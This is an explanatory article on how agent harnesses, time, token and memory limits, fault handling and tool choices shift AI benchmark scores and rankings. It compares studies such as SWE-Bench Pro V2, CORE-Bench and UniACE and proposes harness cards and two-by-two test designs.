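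It also helps to test directly whether the harness affects models differently, rather than count changes in rank. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open models in five harnesses on 156 simulated bank-service cases. One Qwen model ranked first, with 93.6% of cases correct, when a second copy of the model reviewed each action. It ranked last, with 82.1%, when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt. But the test of whether the harness affected the four models differently gave p = 0.07, meaning that if the harnesses affected all four alike, chance would produce differences at least this large about 7% of the time. Huyut takes the changes in rank as a warning against relying on one harness and does not treat the rankings as reliable.

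### What stayed stable in Ndzomga's study?

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to contradict the reversals. It used data from eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, and found that the rank order of agents remained stable in new harnesses while predictions of their scores became much worse.

Ndzomga wanted to save money by running only part of a benchmark. This meant selecting a subset of tasks using the results from all harnesses except one, then testing whether results on that subset could predict the full scores and ranking of the agents in the remaining harness.

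Ndzomga measured the accuracy of the score predictions with R², which is 1 when they are perfect. With the best selection method, R² was 0.90 when the subset was chosen from results that included the same harnesses, and 0.65 when the harness was new. For rankings, Ndzomga used Kendall's τ, which compares the agents two at a time. In a new harness, τ was 0.80, which means that 90% of pairs were in the right order, since that share is (τ + 1) / 2.

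Ndzomga found that the tasks that separate strong agents from weak ones in familiar harnesses mostly do so in an unfamiliar one too. This doesn't show that models keep their order when the harness changes. On the full set of Terminal-Bench tasks, Li and colleagues found GPT ahead of Claude in PI but behind it in OpenHands. A subset of tasks that gave the same two rankings would have predicted both correctly, even though the models swapped places.

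The range of agents also affects how easy their order is to predict. Terminal-Bench 2.0, the largest of the eight benchmarks, had 101 agents in the data, so most pairs are probably far apart in score and easy to order. Predictions can be right for 90% of all pairs and still often be wrong about the few agents at the top, which are usually the ones readers want to compare.

### How large a lead is safe?

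Most of the findings are consistent with the harness changing the order of models mainly when their scores are close. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models can improve a harness, clearly separated seven of ten pairs of models. The three models in the middle were too close to separate, and their order differed between OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Starace's top three and the models on TUA-Bench showed much the same pattern.

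But a model with a large lead in one harness can still fall behind in another. The table shows the largest reversal between two models in each of four experiments, in percentage points. For Starace's study, it uses the Level 2 results and excludes the defective runs.

| Experiment | Lead in one harness | Lead in another |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GLM-5.1 by 5 | Kimi K2.6 by 2.5 |
| Starace | GPT-5.5 by 21 | Claude Opus 4.7 by 6 |
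| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra by 30 | Claude Opus 5 by 8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Next by 21 | GLM-4.7-Flash by 29 |

These are the most extreme cases from many comparisons, so chance has probably exaggerated them. In each of the last two experiments, one model also did far worse than usual in one harness. Claude solved 30% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in PI and 57% in OpenHands, and Qwen solved 22 tasks in SWE-agent and 63 in OpenHands. A model can lose a lead of 20 or 30 points if it works badly with the harness. The changes were much smaller in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which compared three versions of one team's harness.

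A score from a single harness can't reveal such a mismatch, so Starace suggests running a benchmark in at least one other harness. If a 20-point lead shrinks to 2, the first result was partly due to the harness. If the lead stays near 20, there is better reason to attribute it to the models. Sonnet 4.5's lead over GPT-5 stayed near 20 points even though both models lost half or more of their scores.

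## Do time limits, turn limits and technical faults favour some models?

Time limits cause some of the score gaps between harnesses. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark, ran out of time. Extending the limit closed a 20-point gap between harnesses for GPT-5.4 and shrank a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini to 5 points. The lower-scoring setups had lost points mostly because they were too slow, not because they couldn't solve the tasks.

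A limit can also confound a comparison between models if it stops one more often than another and the test isn't meant to measure speed or efficiency. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 programming tasks. One submits the first solution that looks right. The other runs the project's tests after every change and revises its work if something breaks, so it takes about twice as long. These invented figures show how many tasks each solves.

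| Time limit | Quick model | Thorough model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 56 | 31 |
| 30 minutes | 61 | 52 |
| 60 minutes | 62 | 73 |

The quick model leads by 9 tasks with a 30-minute limit but trails by 11 with a 60-minute limit. Both results are correct for their limits, and which is more useful depends on whether the user would wait an hour.

### Turns, tokens and context

Published limits differ widely. The first five rows below show how Artificial Analysis runs each test, and a dash means it gives no figure.

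| Test | Turns | One command | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents-AA (banking, consulting and law) | 200 | 60 seconds | – |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | 250 | 10 minutes | – |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 500 | 20 minutes | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 500 | 30 seconds | 8 hours |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 1,000 | 30 seconds | Varies by task |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, harness test | No limit | 30 seconds in one harness | 50 minutes |

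A turn limit favours models that do more in each turn. Opening six files at once uses one turn, while opening them one by one uses six. In APEX-Agents-AA, the agent must add most tools to its set before it can use them, so a model that inspects each tool first has fewer turns left for the task.

A token limit favours models that write little. The effect is larger than it looks if the limit includes the text a model reads, because the harness normally resends the conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, then n turns use

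1,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. A budget of 5 million lasts for about 100 turns, and doubling it to 10 million buys only about 41 more. A model that adds 2,000 tokens per turn gets about 70 turns from the first budget.

Many services also limit the length of a single reply. Terminal-Bench's announcement of version 4.0 reports that Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Sonnet sometimes exceeded its reply limit or ran out of time. The organisers hadn't switched on a setting that allows replies of up to 128,000 tokens, so the setup may have caused some of those failures.

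The context window can act as another limit. Terminal-Bench 4.0's harness never shortens the conversation, so a model that adds 1,000 tokens per turn would fill a 200,000-token window after 200 turns, while one with a million-token window could use all 500 turns allowed. In GDPval-AA, the agent summarises the conversation at 70% of its own window, so a model with a small window has to summarise more often and has more chances to lose a detail. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, instead triggered the summary at 130,000 tokens for every model. This makes the conditions more equal but removes some of the benefit of a large window.

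### Time on the clock

A model's score under a time limit depends on more than how fast it writes. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that running tools took 54% to 73% of the time for every model it measured, so the time budget mostly limited how much code the agent could run. Claude Sonnet 5 was more sensitive to the time budget than the open models in that study, although it took fewer steps per minute.

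Less reasoning doesn't always save time either, because a model that reasons too little may take more wrong steps. In one comparison in *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium increased the score from 33.6% to 57.6% and cut the average time from 492 to 268 seconds. But on OSWorld, an easier benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% at both settings and took about twice as long at medium. A time limit could therefore favour more reasoning on one benchmark and less on another.

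How a benchmark grades unfinished work can matter as much as the limit itself. In the main results of *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs reached the 50-minute limit, but 65 of them still passed because the grader used whatever changes the agent had made by then. *TML-Bench* (2026), a set of data-science tasks, marks a run as timed out even if a submission file exists. Under that rule, Gemini would have lost those 65 of its 609 passes, and its score would have fallen from 94.9% to 84.7%. If no other system had lost any passes, Gemini would have dropped from seventh of eleven to last.

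Agents that know the time limit can also adjust to it. *OWE-Bench* repeated its tasks, changing only the time limit and the limit stated in the instructions. Both the time the agents spent working and their scores changed. An agent that expects to have ten hours may spend the first two exploring, which would leave no time for the rest of the task if the limit were two hours.

### Three harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro V2

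A time limit on each command mainly affects agents that need to run something slow. If a project's tests take two minutes and the harness stops every command after 30 seconds, the agent has to start the tests in the background and check on them later. A model that doesn't do this may keep restarting the same tests.

The harness test in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, from October 2026, gives some idea of how much a time limit can lower scores. It ran three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 642 tasks from real open-source software. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, PI and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no command time limit. All the models had a million-token context window and no limit on turns or reasoning. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with the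 number solved among the 51 hardest in brackets.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | PI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 (43) | 96.6 (44) | 96.4 (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 (45) | 96.0 (41) | 97.7 (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9 (29) | 84.1 (21) | 91.6 (32) |

The command limit did not obviously lower scores. Every model scored slightly lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenCode, but the differences, from 0.2 to 1.7 points, could easily be due to chance. Only Inkling was affected much, scoring 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in PI than in the other two harnesses. GLM overtook Kimi in PI, but by only four tasks.

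The researchers conclude that the harness mainly changed token use. Kimi used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in PI and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM used 3.5 to 3.7 million in every harness. This conclusion depends on having no token limit. With a limit of 2 million tokens per task, Kimi would presumably fail many more tasks in mini-swe-agent than in PI, and the difference in token use would become a difference in scores. A limit would also stop many runs that would have failed anyway, since the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the median solved one.

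The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, and the harness explained 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that the harness mattered far more than the model, but they had chosen three models of nearly equal ability. Here, Inkling was clearly weaker than the other two models.

A technical fault also affected the scores. PI and OpenCode gave the agent one copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, while the grader used another. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a software component with its own copy, and the grader crashed on that component. The researchers counted all 13 as failures. In PI, five of these trials were Kimi's and two were GLM's. If all seven had passed, GLM would have led Kimi in PI by one task instead of four.

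### Memory and processors

The sandbox also has limited memory and processor power. Some programs briefly need a lot of memory, and a strict limit can end the whole run when they do. Anthropic noticed the problem when as many as 6% of its Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks failed because of sandbox errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

Anthropic ran the benchmark with six resource settings to measure the effect (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026). The strictest setting gave each task exactly the resources in the benchmark's specification and shut down any sandbox that exceeded them. The loosest had no limit. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

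| Resources | Sandbox errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3 times the specification | 2.1% | About +2 points, within chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Up to three times the specified resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The agent could also use methods that need more memory, such as installing large packages or running demanding tests.

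One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Under a strict memory limit, some language models run out of memory before writing any code because they first install a standard set of data-science packages. Others stay within the limit by writing the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions. The limit therefore favours the second approach, although a professional with an ordinary computer might well prefer the first.

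The main experiment used only one model, so it can't show how often such limits change a ranking. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction for its other models, though the size varied, and didn't rigorously test other developers' models. The experiment is better evidence against comparing scores from different sandboxes. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

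Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) warns that luck alone may also explain an increase from 31% to 33% in a single run.

Some published scores come from different test conditions. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) report in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that developers generally follow Terminal-Bench 2's memory and time limits, but that Qwen's published figures come from runs without them. In their own tests, removing the limits raised scores by roughly 5 to 10%. A direct comparison with other developers' figures may therefore overrate Qwen by about that much.

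Limits can also be too tight for the task itself. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, task writers set limits based on the resources they had used themselves, and Buchanan and colleagues found that the agent, the grading program or even the reference solution sometimes hit those limits. They fixed this by giving the reference solution at least 1.5 times the resources it needed. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to choose limits that should have little effect on scores, and leading models now rarely run out of time.

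### Scores as curves

Let S(b) be the share of tasks that a model solves using no more than b, where b can be tokens, minutes or dollars per task. The usual score is one point on the curve of S(b), at the limit the tester chose. If two models' curves cross, their ranking reverses at that budget, as it did for the quick and thorough models somewhere between 30 and 60 minutes. If a model's curve is still rising at the limit, the score understates what the model can do.

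McFadyen and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, drew such curves for six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They gave each run far more tokens than usual. On the coding and FrontierMath tasks, the models also had a command line and Python. The table shows the average gain beyond a typical published token budget or, where published budgets vary, beyond the highest of them.

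| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The larger budgets also allowed more guesses. A run could submit up to 999 answers, and on four of the five benchmarks it got full credit if any answer was correct. In half of the runs, the model learned after each submission whether it was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. A test that accepts only one answer would probably show a smaller gain. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems.

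Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a low limit can hide part of their lead over older ones. On AISI's own cybersecurity tests, *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task that a model has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 2 hours to 14. Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first.

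The ranking of the models can also depend on whether scores are plotted against cost or time. In *OpenGCUA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, Qwen3.8-Flash scored 60.5 at about $0.38 per task, while GPT-6 Astra scored 75.7 at about $15.26. Someone with a dollar to spend per task would do better with Qwen. But when the limit was on time, Astra scored higher in most settings. The times are less reliable than the costs because they also depend on queues at each provider, which the researchers didn't control.

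Testers often calculate these curves from long runs by checking what the agent had achieved at each point. This avoids running the test again at every limit, but it assumes that an agent with a short limit would have worked in the same way, and the results from *OWE-Bench* suggest that it often wouldn't. *AlphaDiana* (2026) used this method to rescore runs at 17 lower time limits and found that the ranking of four setups stayed the same. However, that finding covers only limits at which every setup kept more than 99% of its accuracy, so the ranking had little room to change.

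A longer time limit can lower a model's score, but a curve that credits the model's first success can't show this because it never falls. *InferenceBench* (2026) gave three Claude models between one and eight hours to make a language model run faster. The stronger ones improved at first and then did slightly worse with longer limits, partly because more of the final runs failed or broke the rules. An agent with more time has more chances to overwrite something that worked.

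### When a run fails for technical reasons

Sometimes a run fails because a server goes down or the sandbox crashes. As with a contaminated run, the tester can count it as wrong, leave it out or repeat it. Suppose models A and B each attempt 100 tasks. A solves 60 and loses 10 runs to server faults, while B solves 63 and loses 2. B leads by 63% to 60% if the lost runs count as wrong, but A leads by 67% to 64% if they are left out.

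| Treatment of lost runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| Leave them out | 66.7% (60 of 90) | 64.3% (63 of 98) |

Which model wins depends on the rule for counting runs that hit a fault. Without the faults, A could have solved between 60 and 70 tasks and B between 63 and 65, so the test doesn't settle which is better. Leaving out the faulted runs often makes a model's score too high, because long runs on hard tasks have more time to hit a fault. This may have happened with the interrupted Claude runs in Starace's study.

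Gupta and colleagues count every failure as wrong, whether the agent or the infrastructure caused it, because leaving runs out can inflate the score. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure difficulties, according to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

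Counting a failed run as wrong makes sense when the agent caused the failure, for example by starting a program that never ends. If the provider's server failed, repeating the run is fairer. In its harness test, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* allowed one retry for any attempt that had not passed and had either reached the time limit or been stopped by an infrastructure fault. The rule applied to every combination of model and harness, but slow combinations reached the time limit more often and so got more retries.

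Artificial Analysis repeats a failed request to a model up to 30 times and doesn't publish results affected by persistent faults. In its legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, runs that reach the turn limit are not retried and score zero on the grading criteria. *OWE-Bench* reports that 91% of its runs ended with the agent's own final submission, 7% reached the time limit without one, and 2% ended because of a technical failure or had no recorded ending. Technical failures therefore had little effect on the results overall, though a single model could still have had more than its share.

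## Should every model get the same tools or the tools that suit it best?

Tools are harder to equalise than time limits, because models differ in which tools they use well. A tester can run all the models in one fixed setup (a locked harness) or run each model in the setup in which it performs best. Both practices are common, and scores from the two often appear side by side.

### The case for a locked harness

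Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for a locked harness in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*. They compare such a harness to a wind tunnel, which fixes the density, temperature and speed of the air so that only the shape of the wing changes between runs. If two models have the same prompts, tools, memory and limits, a difference in their scores comes from the models or from how well each one suits the shared setup.

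A locked harness also limits tuning. Epoch AI warns in its newsletter that customising the harness for each model risks hill-climbing, which means adjusting the setup until the score on those particular tasks goes up. Part of such a gain is luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a prompt, and repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the 20 scores will typically be about 1.9 points above the versions' true average, an advantage that a rival who tried only one version doesn't get.

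Artificial Analysis uses one harness for all models in each of its tests, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, tests every model in the same plain harness. The organisers of SWE-bench used one system prompt for all models in February 2026. The programmer Simon Willison called this important for a fair comparison, but noted that it doesn't measure the quality of the different harnesses. A fixed harness can also test only models that outsiders can connect to it. Willison pointed out that OpenAI's best coding model at the time, GPT-5.3-Codex, was missing from the SWE-bench results, perhaps because OpenAI did not yet offer it through its programming interface.

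### The case for each model's best setup

Developers increasingly build a model and its harness for each other. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes a trend towards co-evolution, in which developers use records of earlier runs to update both. A customer who pays for Claude Code or Codex gets the model and harness together, so a test that puts the model in an unfamiliar harness may measure a combination that few customers use.

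The Princeton team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely coupled, so one harness could serve every model. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, from December 2025, describes how that assumption failed. In CORE-Bench, an agent must reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. The team had tested all models in its own CORE-Agent harness. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini reported that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, and the team checked the result.

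| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | about 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |

Opus 4.5 trailed the older Opus 4.1 by 9 points in the shared harness but led it by about 36 in Claude Code. The benchmark has only about 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's drop after switching to Claude Code could be chance, but Opus 4.5's 36-point rise is much too large to be. The team was unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones. After the team corrected several grading errors, Opus 4.5 reached 95%.

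Most developers act on this view when they publish scores from their own harnesses. Epoch AI's newsletter, which gives its authors' own opinions, recommends comparing models in a standard harness and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do.

Nobody knows when they have found a model's best setup. The Princeton team published its 42% result only a week before it learned of the better setup. A developer with a large engineering team can also search for longer than a university can, so a comparison of best setups partly measures how much effort went into finding each one.

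### Tracing two large gaps

Zhang and colleagues give two examples of how much a harness can raise a model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 72% to 75% in xAI's own harness. In both cases, the lower score is easier to trace.

The 45.9% comes from Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro. According to its research site, Scale Labs, Scale ran the models in SWE-agent. Zhang and colleagues took the 55.4% from Morph, which sells a search tool for coding agents. Quesma (2026) labels that figure self-reported in a chart. Other results for the same model are lower.

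| Harness | Who ran it | Claude Opus 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Scale AI | 45.9 |
| Claude Code | Augment Code | 49.8 |
| Cursor | Augment Code | 50.2 |
| Terminus-2, command line only | CAIS | 51.4 |
| Not named | Anthropic, as CAIS quotes it | 51.6 |
| Auggie | Augment Code, which makes it | 51.8 |
| Claude Code | Self-reported | 55.4 |

The Augment Code figures come from Joobandi (2026), *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*. In that test, Claude Code scored 3.9 points above Scale's figure, not 9.5, and a bare command line did slightly better than that in the CAIS run. Scale gives its own score a margin of 3.6 points either way, so a gap of 3.9 could be chance. CAIS also took two precautions that Joobandi does not mention, hiding each project's later history, which contains the fixes, and blocking GitHub. The 9.5-point gap may be real for one run, but it is a poor estimate of what Claude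 Code usually adds.

The evidence for the Grok figures is weaker. Vals AI's *Grok 4* page lists 58.6% on SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues cite Vals AI and an Anthropic article about Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the comparison with xAI's harness. The Anthropic article dates from January 2025, six months before Grok 4 came out, so it can't be the source of Grok's score. Without a description of xAI's run, readers can't tell how much of the 13-to-16-point gap came from the harness and how much from the budget, the number of attempts or the version of the model.

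CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* provides better evidence because one team ran both setups. It reports scores for OpenAI's models in Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, and in OpenAI's own Codex. All figures are percentages of the 731 public tasks.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex, run by CAIS | Developer's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
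| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | – | 53.4 |

OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4 is 7.2 points above the standardised one. Switching to Codex, OpenAI's harness, accounts for 4.2 of those points. The other 3.0 remained when CAIS used Codex, so they must come from other settings, the precautions against looking up fixes, or chance. The harness therefore cannot be assumed to explain the whole gap between a developer's score and an independent one.

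### How a plain harness can favour some models

CAIS chose the Terminus-2 harness because no model developer had designed it around its own product. But the change of harness reversed the order of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points in the developers' reports and trails by 6.2 in Terminus-2.

A bare command line contains nothing made for a particular model, but it suits models that learned in training to edit files with ordinary commands and handicaps those that learned to use a special editing tool. OpenAI's models, for instance, have a tool called apply_patch, which takes a list of changes in a set format, while Anthropic's have a text editor with its own commands. CAIS did not test whether the missing tool explains GPT-5.4's lower score, but the smaller GPT models, which may be worse at improvising, lost even more. GPT-5.4 led nano by 13 points in Terminus-2 and by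 under 3 in Codex.

Epoch AI gives every model both kinds of editing tool. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, it chose them because they belong to the two leading interfaces for coding models and other developers often adopt them. This is fairer to OpenAI and Anthropic than providing only a command line, but a model whose developer follows neither convention still has to use another developer's tools.

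The same thing happens in less visible parts of the harness. Suppose a model writes a tool call with a stray comma. A strict harness rejects the call, while a lenient one repairs it, so a strict harness lowers the scores of models that make such errors. The interface used to reach the model also affects scores. Many testers reach every model through an interface that copies OpenAI's older one, because nearly all providers support it. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that MiniMax found a difference of 23 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark between that interface and MiniMax's own. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

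A leaderboard can also be labelled standardised when its entries ran under different conditions. Scale's public SWE-bench Pro board put GPT-5.4 at 59.1% and Opus 4.6 at 51.9%. According to the board's footnotes, reproduced on Morph's page, GPT-5.4 ran in mini-swe-agent and Opus 4.6 in Scale's earlier harness, so the 7-point gap was not measured under equal conditions. Some other entries had a limit of 50 turns instead of 250. On Scale's 276 private tasks, where both models ran in mini-swe-agent, Opus scored 47.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 43.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

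### Which decision is the score for?

Separating a model from its harness may seem artificial, because nobody uses a model without one. Zhang and colleagues accept that companies deploy agents this way, but argue that a test which ranks models has to isolate what the model contributes. Otherwise, readers will credit the model with the engineering in the harness. Both points are sound, and which one matters depends on what the reader has to decide.

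| Decision | Test that would inform it |
|---|---|
| Which coding agent to buy | Each product as sold, with its price |
| Which model to put into software a firm already has | Every candidate inside that software |
| Whether a new training method improved a model | The old and new versions in one fixed harness, then in a second one |
| How much harm somebody could do with a model | The strongest setup the testers can build |

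Neither kind of public score directly measures how well a model will work in a firm's own software, because that software is a different harness from those used in the tests. A score from a similar locked harness gives a reasonable first estimate, but a trial on fifty of the firm's own tasks would be more informative.

A locked harness can understate the risk a model poses. CAIS uses its results to inform discussions of AI safety. A uniform setup is good for tracking progress over time but a poor guide to the most a model can do. GPT-5.4 nano scored 37% in Terminus-2 and 52% in Codex, which anyone with access to the model could also have used.

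The objection is partly right, since every score depends on the harness used. A model's general ability would have to be some average over harnesses, and nobody has agreed which ones to include or how to weight them. Zhang and colleagues leave this question open. If half the harnesses in the average came from one developer, that developer's models would probably look better.

### Designs that serve both purposes

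The simplest remedy is to publish two scores for each model, one from a standard harness and one from the best available. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* does this for some models in its test of answering questions about large codebases. GPT-5.4 scores 40.8 in Codex and 36.3 in mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 33.3 in Claude Code and 30.0 in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.4 leads by 7.5 points when each model uses its developer's harness and by 6.3 when both use mini-SWE-agent, so the choice of harness hardly affects the comparison. The lead is less certain, since Scale ranks the two models joint second in their developers' harnesses.

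Gemini 3.1 Pro's only score on that board is 13.5, with mini-SWE-agent, so comparing it with GPT-5.4's 40.8 would mix the two kinds of result. Best-effort scores also need their own rules. A tester could allow the same engineering time and money for every model, tune each setup on practice tasks, and then run the real test once.

A two-by-two grid tests two models in each of two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues call this the smallest valid design for separating the effect of the model from that of the harness, as long as the tasks and their order, the grading, the model settings and the stopping rules stay the same. The interaction, D, is model A's gain from switching harnesses minus model B's.

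On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from Claude Code and Opus 4.1 lost almost 10, so D, the difference between those changes, is about 45 points. With so few tasks, the standard error of D is about 14 points, but D is still about three times that. If D were near zero, the gap between the two models would have been about the same with either harness.

When comparing rival products, it is most useful to test both models in each developer's own harness. If model A beats model B in both harnesses, its lead does not depend on which of the two is used. If each model wins only in its own developer's harness, the ranking depends on the harness, and a table that reports each model only in its own developer's harness would not show this.

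Zhang and colleagues also suggest reporting partial eta squared for larger grids. It divides the variation due to the interaction by that variation plus random error. The measure tends to be too high in small grids, and a high value does not mean that any models changed rank, so they recommend counting the reversals as well.

To find out what one tool contributes, a tester can run the same model in the same harness with the tool and without it. Each task then serves as its own control. If the tool turns g wrong answers right and l right answers wrong on n tasks, then roughly

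gain = (g − l) / n, with standard error √(g + l) / n

Morph ran such a test in March 2026 on its own search tool, WarpGrep, and reports that it added 2.1 to 2.2 points for every model on SWE-bench Pro, or about 16 of 731 tasks. If a model solved 40 tasks only with the tool and 24 only without it, the gain would be twice its standard error. If the counts were 100 and 84, the same gain could easily be luck. The published average doesn't show these counts, so testers should report both.

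Zhang and colleagues say that adding this tool reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and they treat the reversal as a sign of interaction between model and tool. But a tool that gives every model nearly the same gain can only reverse models that were about 0.1 points apart. If the gap was wider, one model must have had the tool while the other lacked it, so the reversal is not evidence that the tool suits one model better.

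Removing tools can also raise a score. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which the web company Vercel cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

A reader can't use any of these designs without knowing what the harness was. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a harness card, a short seven-part form to accompany every score. Epoch AI already publishes enough about its SWE-bench Verified setup to fill one in.

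| Part of the card | What it records | Epoch AI's standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox and limits | Linux container, 2 million new tokens and 20 million reused ones |
| Tools | What the model can call | Command line and two kinds of file editor |
| Context | What the model sees at each turn | The conversation so far |
| Scheduling | The loop, retries and stopping | One action per turn, with a reminder of the tokens left |
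| Observability | What the tester logs | Full prompt in a public log viewer |
| Verification | Checks during the run | No separate checking step |
| Governance | Permissions and prohibitions | No network, no later project history, no changes to the tests |

A card shows where two harnesses differ but not how much each difference affects the score. It also doesn't stop a developer from trying several harnesses and publishing only the most flattering score, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It would help if the card also stated how many setups the developer tried.

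### The unified frameworks of 2026

Zhu, Sun and colleagues think disclosure is not enough and want the whole field to share one framework for comparing models. Each benchmark would keep its own instructions, tools and environment, and the framework would standardize everything else, such as how the agent remembers earlier steps and how the harness parses its tool calls. Developers could still build whatever products they liked. The framework would have numbered versions and a public process for changes, and nobody would compare scores across versions.

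UniACE, by some of the same researchers, puts this into practice. Zhu and colleagues moved seven existing benchmarks into one harness, kept each benchmark's definition of success, and added a common record of steps, tokens, time and types of failure. Some scores were higher than in the original harnesses and others were lower. On τ-bench Retail, a customer-service test, GPT-4o originally scored 61.2% and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 20.0%. In UniACE, GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 55.7%.

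The reversal is evidence that harnesses matter, as the team says, but it also shows a risk of unified frameworks. GPT-4o is the newer and generally stronger model. After reading the trajectories, the team suggests that it lost partly because its longer replies delayed tool calls or broke the expected format. Someone who saw only the UniACE score would conclude that the older model was better at customer service.

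The failure records support the same conclusion. In UniACE, 37.8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures were replies that the harness could not parse, compared with 16.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of those failures would matter in any harness, but a more forgiving parser might have prevented others. UniACE also reaches models through the interface that copies OpenAI's, the choice that lowered MiniMax's score by 23 points elsewhere. The team says that UniACE makes the effects of the harness explicit but does not remove them.

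Zhu, Sun and colleagues recommend basing the shared harness on smolagents, an open-source library. The Princeton team used the same library to build CORE-Agent, the harness in which Opus 4.5 scored 42%, compared with 78% in another harness. The library may not have caused the lower score, since the team added its own instructions. But the wind-tunnel comparison fails here because a model, unlike a wing, may have spent much of its training in one particular harness. Requiring every model to use a different harness doesn't remove the resulting advantage or handicap.

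Other shared systems let each agent keep its own harness. Harbor, which CAIS used for its tests, runs complete agents this way on many benchmarks in a common environment. This approach works for comparing products, but it can't separate the model's effect on the score from that of the rest of the agent.

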